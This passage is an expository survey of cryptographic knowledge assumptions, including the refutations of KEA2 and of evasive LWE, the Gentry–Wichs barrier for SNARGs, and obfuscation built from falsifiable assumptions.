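### Why exhibiting an adversary refutes nothing

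A single efficient program that factors would refute the hardness of factoring. Under KEA1, for every efficient program A there is an efficient extractor E that finds the exponent whenever A outputs a valid pair, except with negligible probability. Refuting KEA1 therefore requires an efficient program A for which every efficient extractor fails, and there are infinitely many extractors to rule out.

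To refute KEA1, a critic must show that every efficient extractor fails. This is a hardness claim, which cryptographers can seldom prove outright, so the refutations described below all depend on some other unproven assumption. Refuting the assumption that factoring is hard would only require an efficient way to factor.

Suppose a critic writes a program that chooses c by some elaborate process, then scrambles the code so that nobody can read it. The program outputs valid pairs, and no outsider can find the exponents. KEA1 still holds for this program, because the critic's own unscrambled copy, changed to print c, is an extractor. KEA1 only requires that an extractor exist, even if nobody could find it by studying the scrambled program.

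*The Knowledge-of-Exponent Assumptions and 3-Round Zero-Knowledge Protocols* (2004), by Mihir Bellare and Adriana Palacio, compares extractors with the simulators that define zero-knowledge proofs. It gives the example of a well-known protocol by Manuel Blum, in which the prover sends scrambled copies of a graph and the verifier replies with random challenges. A cheating verifier could instead compute its challenges by hashing the graphs. It is hard to imagine a simulator for this verifier, but nobody has proved that none exists.

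### The assumption that Bellare and Palacio refuted

In 1998 Satoshi Hada and Toshiaki Tanaka announced a three-message zero-knowledge protocol for every statement in NP, meaning every statement with a short, easily checked proof. A cheating prover had only a negligible chance of success. Such protocols are difficult to design because the usual kind of simulator, which runs the verifier without looking inside it, cannot work with so few messages. Hada and Tanaka used KEA1 to show that the verifier learns nothing and a new assumption, KEA2, to show that the prover cannot cheat, and they also assumed that discrete logarithms are hard to compute. Their first formal statements of the two knowledge assumptions were flawed, and they published corrected versions in 1999.

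In KEA2, the adversary receives the numbers g, A = gᵃ, B = gᵇ and X = gᵃᵇ, and has to output a pair (C, Y) such that Y = Cᵇ. It could pick c and output either C = gᶜ with Y = Bᶜ, or C = Aᶜ with Y = Xᶜ. The assumption is that these are the only ways, so for every adversary there must be an extractor that returns a c for which gᶜ = C or Aᶜ = C.

But an adversary can also combine the two methods. It picks two exponents, r and s, and outputs C = gʳAˢ and Y = BʳXˢ. In the toy group, take g = 2, a = 3 and b = 5, so that the adversary receives 2, 8, 9 and 16. If it picks r = 3 and s = 5, the calculation goes like this:

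- C = 2³ × 8⁵, which leaves 8 × 16 = 128, or 13 modulo 23.
- Y = 9³ × 16⁵, which leaves 16 × 6 = 96, or 4 modulo 23.

The pair is valid, since 13⁵ leaves a remainder of 4. To satisfy KEA2, the extractor must return 7 (because 2⁷ leaves 13) or 6 (because 8⁶ leaves 13). The adversary knows only 3 and 5. Computing 7, which is 3 + 5a reduced modulo 11, requires the secret a, and so does computing 6. With eleven exponents, anyone can find both by trial and error, but in a group of realistic size the adversary seems to have no way of finding either.

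The example leaves open the possibility that some clever extractor might succeed. Bellare and Palacio ruled this out by showing that any extractor for this kind of adversary would also compute discrete logarithms. Adversaries in the corrected version of KEA2 make no random choices, so they fixed r = s = 1, and the adversary always outputs C = gA and Y = BX.

Now suppose an extractor for this adversary exists, and you want to find the exponent a behind some number A. Pick b yourself, compute B = gᵇ and X = Aᵇ, and give the extractor g, A, B and X. These look exactly like the inputs it expects, so it almost always returns a c of one of the two permitted kinds. If gᶜ = gA, then a = c − 1. If Aᶜ = gA, then raising A to the power c − 1 gives g, so a is the inverse of c − 1. (In the toy group C is 2 × 8 = 16. The extractor may return 4, which gives a = 3 immediately. Or it may return 5, since 8⁵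 leaves 16, and the inverse of 4 modulo 11 is again 3.)

So if discrete logarithms are hard, no extractor exists and KEA2 is false. The argument covers infinitely many extractors at once because it relies only on the ability that any extractor must have under KEA2. It is a reduction, like Rabin's, with the extractor in place of the machine that finds square roots.

The condition about discrete logarithms is necessary. If they were easy, an extractor could compute the discrete logarithm of C, and KEA2 would be true. But Hada and Tanaka needed KEA2 to be true and discrete logarithms to be hard. These assumptions contradict each other, so their theorem was vacuous.

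### Unfalsifiable in the technical sense, and false

KEA2 was as far outside Naor's classes as KEA1 is. An assumption that is "not falsifiable" in this technical sense lacks a general test for claimed breaks, but it can still be shown to be false. Bellare and Palacio refuted KEA2 with a proof of about a page, which a reader can check without running a program or trusting the authors.

Still, the lack of a test makes a false assumption harder to refute. Someone who finds a factoring method can submit the factors, but someone who had found the pair (13, 4) in 1999 would have had only a suspicion and an open mathematical problem. The combination attack takes one line to write down, and Bellare and Palacio call it surprising that nobody had pointed it out before, yet the refutation came six years after the protocol was announced.

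Refuting KEA2 did not by itself break the protocol. It removed the argument that provers can't cheat, but they might still have been unable to cheat for some other reason. They could in fact cheat, but because of an unrelated bug. The verifier checks that one number the prover sends is the b-th power of another. A prover who sends 1 for both passes this check without knowing anything, since 1ᵇ = 1. In some versions of the protocol, this let a prover prove false statements every time.

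Bellare and Palacio fixed the bug by having the verifier reject the number 1. They then replaced KEA2 with KEA3, which allows for the combination by requiring the extractor to return two exponents, r and s, such that C = gʳAˢ. Assuming KEA3 and the hardness of discrete logarithms, they proved that provers cannot cheat in the corrected protocol. The argument that the verifier learns nothing used only KEA1, so it did not need to change.

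Shai Halevi gave a short argument that KEA3 also implies KEA1. Any adversary against KEA1 is also an adversary against KEA3 that ignores two of its inputs. The KEA1 extractor picks a itself, runs the KEA3 extractor to get r and s, and returns r + as. KEA3 thus recovered Hada and Tanaka's result, but it is the same kind of assumption as before. Bellare and Palacio say they did not manage to weaken the assumption.

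### When the extractor has to read someone else's program

The scrambled program described earlier failed as a counterexample because its author could supply an extractor. This defence depends on fixing the program before choosing the extractor. In a larger protocol, an adversary may pick up information from other components while it runs, which cryptographers call auxiliary input. For KEA1 to be useful there, each adversary must have a single extractor that succeeds for every auxiliary input the adversary might receive. This requirement adds another "for every" quantifier to the assumption, after the choice of extractor.

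The adversary can now be a trivial program that runs whatever code it receives as auxiliary input. The extractor is chosen before the scrambled code arrives, so it cannot have the unscrambled copy built in and would have to reverse-engineer the code. Hada and Tanaka had already noticed that this was a strong requirement.

In 2013, *Indistinguishability Obfuscation vs. Auxiliary-Input Extractable Functions: One Must Fall*, by Bitansky, Canetti and colleagues, turned the suspicion into a theorem by proving that if indistinguishability obfuscators exist, then extractable one-way functions with unrestricted auxiliary input do not. An indistinguishability obfuscator scrambles programs so that, if two programs of the same size compute the same function, nobody can tell which one a scrambled version came from. An extractable one-way function, which generalizes Damgård's idea, is easy to compute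 and hard to reverse, but any program that outputs one of its values must know an input that gives that value.

The proof starts with a program that contains a secret key k. On receiving the public description e of a one-way function, it uses k to compute a random-looking input x and outputs the function's value at x, which we can call y. The adversary receives an obfuscated copy of this program and runs it, so it always outputs a valid y. The extractor receives the same obfuscated copy and has to find an input that gives y. Bitansky and colleagues show in three steps that it can't:

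1. Replace the program with another that computes the same function but doesn't contain x. For the particular description e, the new program has the answer y stored in it, and its key works for every description except e. (Cryptographers call this a punctured key.)
2. The two programs compute the same function, so nobody can tell their obfuscated copies apart. If the extractor succeeded with one and failed with the other, it would tell them apart. It must therefore succeed with the new program about as often as with the old.
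3. Given only the punctured key, x is indistinguishable from a fresh random number. The extractor is now reversing a one-way function at a random point, and by definition no efficient algorithm can do that.

If indistinguishability obfuscators exist, the knowledge-of-exponent assumption with auxiliary input is false in every group where discrete logarithms are hard. In 2013 there were only candidate obfuscators, and these depended on strong, little-studied assumptions. Cryptographers have since constructed obfuscators from better-studied assumptions, which makes the unrestricted version of the knowledge assumption harder to believe.

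A similar argument applies to a stronger kind of obfuscation. Differing-inputs obfuscation is meant to hide which of two programs was scrambled even when the programs behave differently, as long as nobody can find an input on which they differ. It has the form of a knowledge assumption, since anyone who can tell the scrambled versions apart is assumed to know such an input. Garg, Gentry and colleagues (2014), in *On the Implausibility of Differing-Inputs Obfuscation and Extractable Witness Encryption*, showed that if this guarantee held for all programs and all auxiliary inputs, then a specific program, with a specific auxiliary input, could not be obfuscated to hide a specific piece of information.

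They conjecture that this particular information can be hidden. If so, general differing-inputs obfuscation with auxiliary input cannot exist. They reach the same conclusion about extractable witness encryption, in which anyone who can decrypt a message must know a proof of the statement used to encrypt it.

Their conjecture is falsifiable, although the claim it counts against is not. Garg and colleagues point out that anyone who wanted to show that the general kind of obfuscation exists would first have to break the special kind. Garg and colleagues knew of no way to do this for the candidate schemes. Defenders of the untestable assumption therefore have a concrete problem to solve, and others can check any solution. Since the conjecture might be wrong, the general kind is still best described as "implausible" rather than impossible.

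### Evasive LWE and the missing half of a counterexample

The most recent knowledge assumptions to fall come from lattice cryptography, much of which depends on an assumption called learning with errors, or LWE. Somebody picks a secret row of numbers, multiplies it by a public random matrix M modulo some number q, and adds a small random error to each result. The assumption is that nobody can tell the noisy results from random numbers. For example, if q is 23, the secret is (3, 5) and a column of M is (2, 7), the exact result is 6 + 35 = 41, which is 18 modulo 23. An error of 1 would make the published value 19. Without the errors, anyone could recover the secret with ordinary algebra.

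Some advanced schemes also have to publish hints. A hint is a matrix K with small entries for which M × K equals some target matrix P. Anyone can multiply the noisy results for M by K to get noisy results for P, and the errors stay small because K's entries are small. In 2022 Wee and Tsabary independently proposed what is now called evasive LWE, which is roughly the assumption that a hint has no other use.

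The formal version covers every efficient sampler, which is an algorithm that chooses P and may release side information. If the noisy results for M and P together look random to someone who has the side information, then the noisy results for M still look random to someone who also has the hint. The side information includes all the sampler's random choices in the public-coin version, but the sampler may keep some of them secret in the private-coin versions.

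A critic faces the same difficulty here, even though there is no extractor. A counterexample is a sampler for which the "if" part is true and the "then" part is false. The critic can show a challenger that the "then" part is false by distinguishing noisy results from random ones. But the "if" part is true only if no efficient algorithm can distinguish certain things. No demonstration can establish that, so the critic has to derive it from another assumption.

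Brzuska, Ünal and Woo (2024) did this for three private-coin versions in *Evasive LWE Assumptions*, using only standard LWE. One counterexample is for a version where the observer sees M but need not see P. The sampler builds P from two blocks. It chooses the first block together with a column u of small numbers so that the first block times u is zero. It then writes u into the top row of the second block and fills the rest of that block with random numbers.

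In the "if" part, nobody sees P or can read u from it, so everything looks random as long as LWE is hard. In the "then" part, the attacker has both M and the hint K, and multiplies them to get P, which reveals u. The attacker then uses the hint again to get noisy results for the first block and multiplies these by u. The secret cancels out, leaving a small number made up of errors. Random numbers would almost certainly have given a large result, so the attacker can tell the two cases apart, which should be impossible under the assumption.

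This sampler was designed only to break the assumption, and nobody would build a cipher with it. The schemes that relied on evasive LWE used other samplers, so the counterexamples left their security proofs flawed but did not break the schemes themselves. Brzuska and colleagues proposed three narrower families of assumption that excluded the bad cases, and showed that two of the three affected proofs still worked. They later found that these definitions were also too broad, because letting M follow any distribution allowed further simple counterexamples. They now advise using only a uniformly random M.

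Refutations can be wrong too. Wee described an obfuscation-based attack on the private-coin versions of evasive LWE, and Vaikuntanathan, Wee and Wichs later formalized it. For about three years, cryptographers took the attack as the reason to distrust the most general private-coin assumption. Then *A Note on Obfuscation-based Attacks on Private-coin Evasive LWE* (Huang, Hung and Yamada, 2025) showed that the attack did not work and repaired it. The repaired attack needs only standard LWE and a form of witness encryption, whereas the original needed an idealized obfuscator. A published challenge would have exposed the mistake as soon as anyone tried to submit a solution.

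Brzuska and colleagues also have a provable version of this attack. It uses LWE and an obfuscator for programs that always output zero, and it applies to all the private-coin versions. Vaikuntanathan, Wee and Wichs had built such an obfuscator from a private-coin version of evasive LWE. If the technical parameters of the two results are compatible, the assumption yields the obfuscator needed to refute it, much as KEA2's extractor would have computed the discrete logarithms that were supposed to be hard.

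*Simple and General Counterexamples for Private-Coin Evasive LWE* (2025) gives a direct counterexample, without such tools, to all known private-coin versions, apparently including the narrower families proposed the year before. It uses a zeroizing attack, in which the attacker combines published values so that the large, random-looking parts cancel and expose the small errors. In *Zeroizing attacks against evasive and circular evasive LWE*, Agrawal, Modi and colleagues (2025) report attacks on the public-coin version, which had seemed safer. As far as they know, these are the first attacks in that setting. A related preprint, *Evasive LWE*, proposes that the assumption can still be used within certain "safety zones". The same thing happened with KEA2 and KEA3, where the critics revised the assumption to exclude the cases they had just found.

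### The case for the simplest forms

KEA1 without auxiliary input has a much better record. Bellare and Palacio stressed that they had found no weakness in it, and nobody has refuted it in 35 years. The refutation of KEA2 shows that cryptographers can demonstrate at least some flaws in such assumptions, so this record is decent evidence that no other simple combination breaks KEA1. It is weaker evidence against a strange adversary that has no extractor but for which nobody can prove this.

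Defenders also have a mathematical argument in the generic group model, where the attacker treats group elements as meaningless labels and can only multiply them, divide them and check whether two are equal. Given g and A = gᵃ, the attacker can build only pairs of the form C = gʳAˢ and Y = gᵗAᵛ. A pair is valid only if Y = Cᵃ, which requires t + va = ra + sa².

The attacker doesn't know a, which is chosen at random from an enormous range. Modulo a prime, a quadratic equation has at most two solutions unless all its coefficients are zero. So, except with negligible probability, the coefficients are all zero, which means s = 0, t = 0 and v = r. Then C = gʳ, and r can be read off the list of multiplications the attacker performed, so KEA1 is a theorem in this model.

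The same calculation for KEA2's four inputs leaves C = gʳAˢ, with r and s both free, which is exactly the form KEA3 allows. Anyone who had done this calculation in 1998 would have found the flaw in KEA2. The check takes little work, and a knowledge assumption about groups that fails it should be rejected.

Passing the check is weaker evidence, because real attackers see actual numbers. The fastest known methods for computing discrete logarithms modulo a prime work by factoring those numbers into small primes, which the generic model forbids. The more permissive algebraic group model lets attackers see the numbers but requires them to state how they built each element they output from the elements they received. This requirement is convenient for proofs, but the model can't support KEA1, because attackers must hand over what the extractor was supposed to find.

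A better defence is to construct an extractor. Bitansky and colleagues built a generalized kind of extractable one-way function with an explicit extractor, based on relatively standard assumptions such as a strong form of LWE. The extractor works for adversaries whose auxiliary input has a length limit fixed in advance. For these functions, the claim that a program must know an input follows from testable assumptions. But the functions are new constructions, and the result does not provide an extractor for Damgård's original assumption.

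Ran Canetti, who co-wrote that work, had earlier argued that knowledge of exponent should not be called an assumption. His slides for a panel on cryptographic assumptions, *It's Not The Assumption, It's The Reduction*, begin with a hypothetical proof that P = NP that gives no usable algorithm. "No efficient factoring algorithm exists" would then be false, yet nobody would know how to factor efficiently. A reduction to factoring would be as useful as before, because it would still turn any attack on the scheme into a factoring method that nobody has. Canetti concludes that a security theorem should be stated unconditionally, as "we show how to transform" one attack into another.

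Canetti then classifies reductions by how much outside help they need. Ideally, a reduction is a complete algorithm, as Rabin's is. A reduction based on knowledge of exponent reaches a step that requires the adversary's exponent but has no instructions for finding it. He calls such assumptions "holes" in a reduction, which "we fill via external advice".

Anyone who got hold of a machine that broke Rabin's scheme could use it to factor integers. But if a thief broke a scheme whose proof relies on knowledge of exponent, the owner could have the thief's program and still not know how to turn it into a method for computing discrete logarithms. Discrete logarithms might be easy, or the program might have no extractor, and the proof provides no way to find out which.

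## Which cryptography needs unfalsifiable assumptions?

Cryptographers tolerate knowledge assumptions largely because of one tool, the succinct non-interactive argument (SNARG). In the 2011 paper that gave "falsifiable" its current sense, Gentry and Wichs proved that the usual kind of security proof cannot base a full-strength SNARG on any falsifiable assumption. There are several ways around their theorem, but each has a drawback.

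### What a SNARG is for

Suppose you pay a cloud company to run a long computation. You could check the answer by repeating the computation, but then you wouldn't have needed the company. Mathialagan, Devadas and colleagues use this example to introduce SNARGs in *SNARGs for NP & Non-Signaling PCPs, Revisited*. With a SNARG, the company attaches a short proof to its answer, and you can check the proof in far less time than the computation took.

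The statement may also concern something only the prover has. Take a pseudorandom generator G that stretches a 1,000-bit seed into a 2,000-bit string. The obvious way to prove that a string y is an output of G is to send the seed, called the witness. A SNARG might replace the seed with a single 200-bit message. Prover and verifier both use a common reference string, which somebody has to generate honestly beforehand. The SNARG is sound if any efficient cheater has only a negligible probability of getting the verifier to accept a false statement.

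*SNARGs for NP from Unprovability of Mathematical Theorems* (Hsieh, Jain and colleagues, 2026) says the main demand for SNARGs comes from blockchains. It also notes that succinct arguments are much easier to build if the verifier can ask questions. They then require only a hash function for which nobody can find two inputs with the same output. The difficulty comes from limiting the prover to one message.

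### The Gentry–Wichs theorem

The theorem applies to SNARGs that cover all of NP and have adaptive soundness, meaning that they resist a cheater who chooses the false statement after seeing the reference string. No black-box reduction can derive the soundness of such a SNARG from a falsifiable assumption, unless that assumption is false. A black-box reduction can run the adversary and use its output, but has no access to its code. The theorem assumes that some NP problems are hard even for attackers with much more than polynomial time.

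The impossibility result has to be limited to falsifiable assumptions because anyone can "prove" a SNARG sound by assuming that it is sound, as Alice did with her signatures. That assumption is unfalsifiable, since an efficient challenger cannot always tell whether the statement a cheater proved was false.

Barhoush and colleagues retell the proof in their paper on verifying quantum computations. With the generator G as the example, it goes like this:

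1. An honest program picks a random seed, computes y and proves that y is an output of G. It is efficient and breaks nothing.
2. A cheater with unlimited time picks a random 2,000-bit string. At most one string in 2¹⁰⁰⁰ is an output of G, so the statement is almost certainly false. The cheater then searches for a proof that the verifier accepts. Such proofs must usually exist, because otherwise anyone could distinguish G's outputs from random strings by trying all 2²⁰⁰ possible proofs, and G is assumed to withstand an attack of that length. A result called the leakage lemma goes further and shows that the cheater can choose its proofs so that no efficient algorithm can tell its messages from the honest program's.
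3. Suppose a black-box reduction exists. Given access to the cheater, it must win the challenger's game and so break the assumption.
4. Now replace the cheater with the honest program. The reduction and the challenger are both efficient, so even together they can't notice the change, and the reduction still wins. But every program involved is now efficient, and none of them has broken the SNARG. The assumption was therefore false from the start.

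The last step of the argument relies on falsifiability, because a challenger with unlimited time could detect that the statements had changed from false to true, and the reduction might then stop winning. The argument does not apply to a knowledge assumption, which has no challenger to beat.

### Longer proofs, easier statements, earlier choices

Lipmaa and Pavlyk, in *Gentry-Wichs Is Tight*, list what designers can achieve by giving up each condition of the theorem.

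If the proof can be as long as the witness, trying every proof takes as long as trying every seed, and the argument for the cheater fails. Adaptively sound proofs of this length have existed for decades under falsifiable assumptions, but they are too long for applications such as cryptocurrencies.

Designers can also limit the SNARG to statements that an efficient algorithm could check without a proof, such as the output of an ordinary program on a public input. The reduction can then check whether each statement is true, and so distinguish the honest program from the cheater. This restriction allows the simplest version of the cloud example, but not statements about a secret seed. Several such schemes need only the lattice assumption, learning with errors (LWE), or a similarly well-studied assumption.

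*SNARGs under LWE via Propositional Proofs* (Jin, Kalai and colleagues, 2024) gives a scheme that covers a class between these easy statements and all of NP. It works for NP problems in which every false statement has a reasonably short proof, in propositional logic, that it is false. Most researchers doubt that such proofs always exist for the hardest NP problems.

Another option is non-adaptive soundness, where the cheater must commit to a false statement before seeing the reference string. A reduction can then keep the statement fixed and vary the string, so the honest program can't supply a fresh true statement each time. But the guarantee no longer covers a cheater who studies the reference string, which is usually public, and then looks for a false statement that can be "proved" with it.

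Lipmaa and Pavlyk's construction illustrates the difference. It turns a statement into a list of equations, at least one of which fails if the statement is false. In the security proof, a reduction guesses which equation fails and hides the guess in the reference string. With a million equations, the guess is right one time in a million, a loss the reduction can tolerate. But a cheater who sees the string first might choose a statement that satisfies the hidden equation and violates another, so the guess is never right.

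They present this as the first non-adaptively sound SNARG for NP from falsifiable assumptions, one of which is new. It is doubtful whether other cryptographers accept the claim. Hsieh and colleagues later wrote that, without idealized models or knowledge assumptions, the only known SNARGs for all of NP are built from obfuscation and related tools.

Non-adaptive schemes also face a barrier when their reference strings are much shorter than the witness. *On the Impossibility of SNARGs with Short CRS* (Chen and Jin, 2026) rules out black-box reductions from these schemes to falsifiable assumptions if the reduction fixes its queries to the adversary in advance and the number of queries doesn't grow with the size of the statement. The result assumes that a strong kind of pseudorandom generator exists. A different kind of reduction might avoid it, but Chen and Jin observe that every known SNARG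 based on the polynomial hardness of standard assumptions has a reduction that makes just one query. For updatable SNARGs, where a prover can extend a proof as a computation continues, they rule out a broader class of reductions, assuming a strong form of LWE.

### Reductions that use the adversary's code

The cheater in the Gentry–Wichs proof needs unlimited time, so there is no efficient code for a reduction to examine. The theorem therefore doesn't cover reductions that must be given an efficient adversary's code. In 2026, two groups published non-adaptively sound SNARGs whose security proofs use such reductions.

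*SNARGs for NP and Non-Signaling PCPs, Revisited* (Devadas, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) uses LWE and a conjecture about polynomials. Any polynomial in a certain family can be written as a combination of simpler ones, and the conjecture is that this never requires coefficients much larger in total than those of the original. This is a mathematical claim about real numbers, with no adversary or time limit. A counterexample would be a polynomial in the family, together with a proof that every such combination needs much larger coefficients in total.

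The preprint appeared in January. In May, *Low-Norm Nullstellensatz Hypothesis for the AND Code is False* (Jin, 2026) gave a counterexample for which the coefficients must grow exponentially. The core idea came from an AI model, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, and Jin reports verifying and reorganizing the proof. A few days later, one of the people who had proposed the conjecture published more counterexamples. *Counterexamples to the Low-Norm Nullstellensatz Hypothesis* (Lombardi, 2026) describes these, which also refute generalizations that would have served the original purpose. The conjecture had lasted less than five months, compared with about six years for KEA2. As with KEA2, the refutation removed the argument for soundness but did not show how to forge a proof.

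Hsieh and colleagues rely on the difficulty of proving theorems. They start from a variant of the 2024 scheme, which resists any false statement whose falsity has a short proof in Extended Frege, a standard system of propositional logic. If an attack made this scheme accept a false statement, that statement's falsity could have no short Extended Frege proof. The attack would therefore be a way to certify that certain logical truths are hard to prove.

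The only known method of certifying this is to search through all the short proofs, which takes exponential time. Hsieh and colleagues assume, roughly, that no much faster method has a correctness proof within a weak system of arithmetic called APC₁. They then show that the security proof of their scheme can be carried out in APC₁. An attack on the SNARG would supply both the fast method and its correctness proof, and so contradict the assumption. (They also need LWE, an assumption about bilinear maps, which are a special kind of operation on groups, and a widely believed conjecture about removing randomness from algorithms.)

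The new assumption doesn't seem to fit the challenger-and-adversary form, but we can say what would refute it. A critic would have to propose a method, show that it certifies infinitely many logical truths and write out its correctness proof in APC₁. This would also be major progress on a problem that the mathematician Alexander Razborov posed in 2015. The evidence for the assumption is a 1989 theorem by Jan Krajíček and Pavel Pudlák that an even weaker system cannot prove a related kind of statement. This makes the assumption plausible, though few people have tried to attack it yet.

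### How obfuscation came to rest on falsifiable assumptions

The security of an indistinguishability obfuscator looks at least as hard to test as a SNARG's. In the natural game, the adversary submits two programs, receives a scrambled copy of one and guesses which it was. The guess counts only if the programs agree on every input. Checking this by brute force for programs that take 100 bits of input means comparing them on 2¹⁰⁰ inputs, which would take about 40 trillion years at a billion per second. Shortcuts sometimes exist, but nobody expects one that works for all programs.

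Even so, Aayush Jain, Huijia Lin and Amit Sahai showed in 2021 how to build an obfuscator from falsifiable assumptions. The untestable claim that the obfuscator is secure follows from claims that an efficient challenger can test, which is the sort of result Naor hoped to get from security proofs. Barhoush and colleagues note in their paper on quantum obfuscation that, as a consequence, nobody can prove a Gentry–Wichs theorem for ordinary obfuscation unless one of Jain, Lin and Sahai's assumptions is false.

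In exchange, the known constructions need stronger hardness assumptions. Their reductions may take about 2ⁿ times as long as the attack, where n is the length of the program's input, which is long enough to try every input. The designer therefore has to assume that the underlying problems resist attackers with this much extra time (a very large t in Naor's notation), and choose larger keys to match. Each assumption is still a game with an efficient challenger, but its added strength makes it more likely to be false.

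The same trade gives adaptively sound SNARGs. *A Pure Indistinguishability Obfuscation Approach to Adaptively-Sound SNARGs for NP* builds them from only an obfuscator and a one-way function, both secure against attackers with much more than polynomial time. This doesn't contradict Gentry and Wichs, because a reduction that runs for long enough can work out whether y is an output of G, and so distinguish the cheater from the honest program.

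*Universal SNARGs for NP from Proofs of Correctness* (Jin, Kalai and colleagues, 2024) lists the drawbacks. The obfuscator needs three specific hardness assumptions, and no known version uses falsifiable assumptions thought to hold against quantum computers. The SNARG's reference string is as long as the description of the procedure for checking a witness, and it has a special structure, so users must trust whoever generates it.

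Their own scheme avoids the trusted setup, since its reference string is essentially random bits and a hash of them. It is also "universal". Assuming that two more standard tools are secure, the scheme is non-adaptively sound if there is any SNARG for NP of comparable size, even an unknown one, for which Extended Frege has a short proof that honest proofs always pass. A claim that some secure scheme exists is normally hard to refute, because breaking one candidate doesn't rule out the others. But if the two tools are secure, breaking the universal scheme would show that no such SNARG exists.

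### Lattices and quantum computers

A large quantum computer would break the assumption about bilinear maps, one of the three that obfuscation relies on. The obvious replacement would be an assumption about lattices, but Branco, Jain and Srinivasan (2025) report that all current lattice-based obfuscators need new, non-standard assumptions, many of which are known to be broken. They also show that LWE and an obfuscator for pseudorandom functions would be enough to obfuscate every program, provided both have the stronger kind of security.

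Some lattice-based candidates for witness encryption and for a weak form of obfuscation use evasive LWE, an unfalsifiable assumption with known counterexamples to several versions. Candidates for full obfuscation have used newer variants of LWE in which the attacker also receives hints. Barhoush and colleagues describe these variants as falsifiable but ad hoc, and several have been broken. Designers can also rely on heuristic arguments instead of a security proof. *Praxis* (2026), a paper on practical witness encryption, mentions one such candidate, whose designers estimate that a single ciphertext would be about 338 tebibytes.

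Less ambitious schemes can sometimes use a falsifiable consequence of evasive LWE. One is succinct LWE, which *Ciphertext-Policy ABE for NC^1 Circuits with Constant-Size Ciphertexts from Succinct LWE* (2026) uses to encrypt messages for everyone whose attributes satisfy some policy. Succinct LWE is equivalent to ordinary LWE when its parameter ℓ is 1, and it gets stronger as ℓ increases. A counterexample to evasive LWE does not automatically refute succinct LWE, because a consequence of a false assumption can still be true.

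Quantum programs may be even harder to obfuscate under falsifiable assumptions. In August 2026 Barhoush and colleagues proved a Gentry–Wichs-style theorem for witness encryption in which the witness is a quantum state. The result also covers quantum obfuscation, because even an obfuscator for programs that reject every input would provide such encryption. The theorem assumes that some statements with quantum witnesses cannot be verified with two classical messages. Statements with classical witnesses can always be verified this way, since the prover can send the witness.

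The result rules out only reductions that use the same key size as the scheme, send the adversary classical queries, fix all queries in advance and use only honestly generated ciphertexts. It also doesn't cover obfuscators that output a quantum state, as several existing proposals do. It explains why the most direct approaches have failed, but quantum obfuscation from standard assumptions is still possible.

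### What people deploy

In practice, most designers have given up falsifiability. zk-SNARKs are SNARGs that also hide the witness and show that the prover knows it, and Lipmaa and Pavlyk call them the most popular argument systems for NP. Their security proofs use knowledge assumptions or idealized models. Blockchains use zk-SNARKs anyway because the proofs they produce are short and quick to check.

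Requiring the prover to know the witness makes a standard proof even harder. A 200-bit message can't contain a 1,000-bit seed, so an extractor has to get the seed from somewhere else. *Impossibilities in succinct arguments* (Campanelli, Ganesh and colleagues, 2022) proves that, outside idealized models, no extractor that treats the prover as a black box can recover the witness for all of NP, even if the prover must choose the statement first.

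The random-oracle model removes this obstacle because the extractor can see what the prover hashes. *Constant-Size zk-SNARKs in ROM from Falsifiable Assumptions* (Lipmaa, Parisella and Siim, 2024) proves the security of slightly less efficient variants of well-known systems such as Plonk in that model, using one falsifiable assumption about groups and no knowledge assumption.

But the deployed system has to use a real hash function. In the first SNARG, for example, which Silvio Micali published in 1994, the prover writes out a long proof that a verifier could check by reading a few random places, and commits to it with a short string. A hash of that string then selects the places to read. A cheater can't predict these places if the hash is truly random, but if it has an exploitable pattern, the cheater may be able to put the errors where the verifier won't look. Cryptographers have constructed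 artificial schemes that are secure with a random oracle and insecure with every real hash function, although Hsieh and colleagues note that attacks on natural schemes are hard to find.

In December 2025 Ziyi Guan and Eylon Yogev claimed to have replaced the random oracle in Micali's construction using only a strong form of LWE. This would have given a SNARG for all of NP from a single standard assumption. It would not have contradicted Gentry and Wichs, because its soundness was non-adaptive. *Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini* (2026) reports that AI helped find a bug in the paper. The paper has since been revised eight times and is now titled *Micali's SNARG, Function Vector Commitments, and Fiat–Shamir* (Guan and Yogev, 2025). The September 2026 version needs both LWE and a special commitment scheme that they can build only from strong assumptions.

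## Is a falsifiable assumption therefore a good one?

Many bad assumptions are falsifiable. In the current sense of the term, even "this signature scheme is secure" is falsifiable, so anyone who invents a scheme immediately has a falsifiable assumption for it. That assumption may be false, and whoever discovers this may not tell anyone.

### Goldwasser and Kalai's stricter test

Goldwasser and Kalai wanted a standard that would separate safe assumptions from unsafe ones, and feared that the lack of one could harm the credibility of their field. They favour assumptions that take one of two forms:

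- In a search assumption, one efficient algorithm draws a random problem and another checks proposed solutions. The assumption is that no efficient adversary finds a solution with more than negligible probability.
- In a decision assumption, two efficient algorithms each produce random samples. The assumption is that no efficient adversary can tell which algorithm a sample came from noticeably better than by guessing.

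Factoring is a search assumption. Learning with errors can be stated as a decision assumption, since the adversary has to tell noisy results from random numbers. Naor's difference RSA and Alice's assumption about her signatures have neither form, because in both the adversary may request examples before it answers.

An assumption's form doesn't settle whether it is a good one. Goldwasser and Micali's early encryption scheme hides a bit by sending a number that is a square modulo N for one value of the bit and a non-square for the other. The assumption that nobody can tell which was sent is a proper decision assumption, but it also restates the scheme's security. In its favour, mathematicians were interested in recognizing squares long before anyone used them for encryption. Goldwasser and Kalai's governing principle, that an assumption should be independent of the construction, is partly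 about where the problem came from, which no formal definition can capture.

Goldreich criticizes how cryptographers report their assumptions. In *On Cryptographic Assumptions* he compares them with complexity theorists, who also depend on unproven conjectures such as P ≠ NP. He finds it unthinkable that a complexity theorist would use one without stating it, and notes that many papers in that field are about the differences between conjectures. He would like cryptographers to treat their results as arrows on a map, each leading from one or more assumptions to what they make possible. A tool such as obfuscation can also be a starting point on this map. "Obfuscation implies X" may be more informative than "X follows from Y" if Y matters only because it yields obfuscation.

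This is more permissive than Goldwasser and Kalai's approach, since a dubious assumption does little harm on a map if its arrows are labelled. But the map only shows what depends on an assumption, and someone building a product also has to decide whether to believe it. Goldreich adds that a practical assumption goes well beyond the theoretical one because it specifies a key size and the computing power available at a particular time. The theoretical assumption can therefore fail while the practical one holds. According to unwire.hk's *OpenAI、Anthropic 傳突破 RSA 加密技術 全球網絡安全或受威脅 新模型延遲推出惹猜測* (2026), which cites the journal *Nature*, even a proof that factoring takes only polynomial time might yield an algorithm too slow to use.

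### SIKE, a falsifiable assumption that was false

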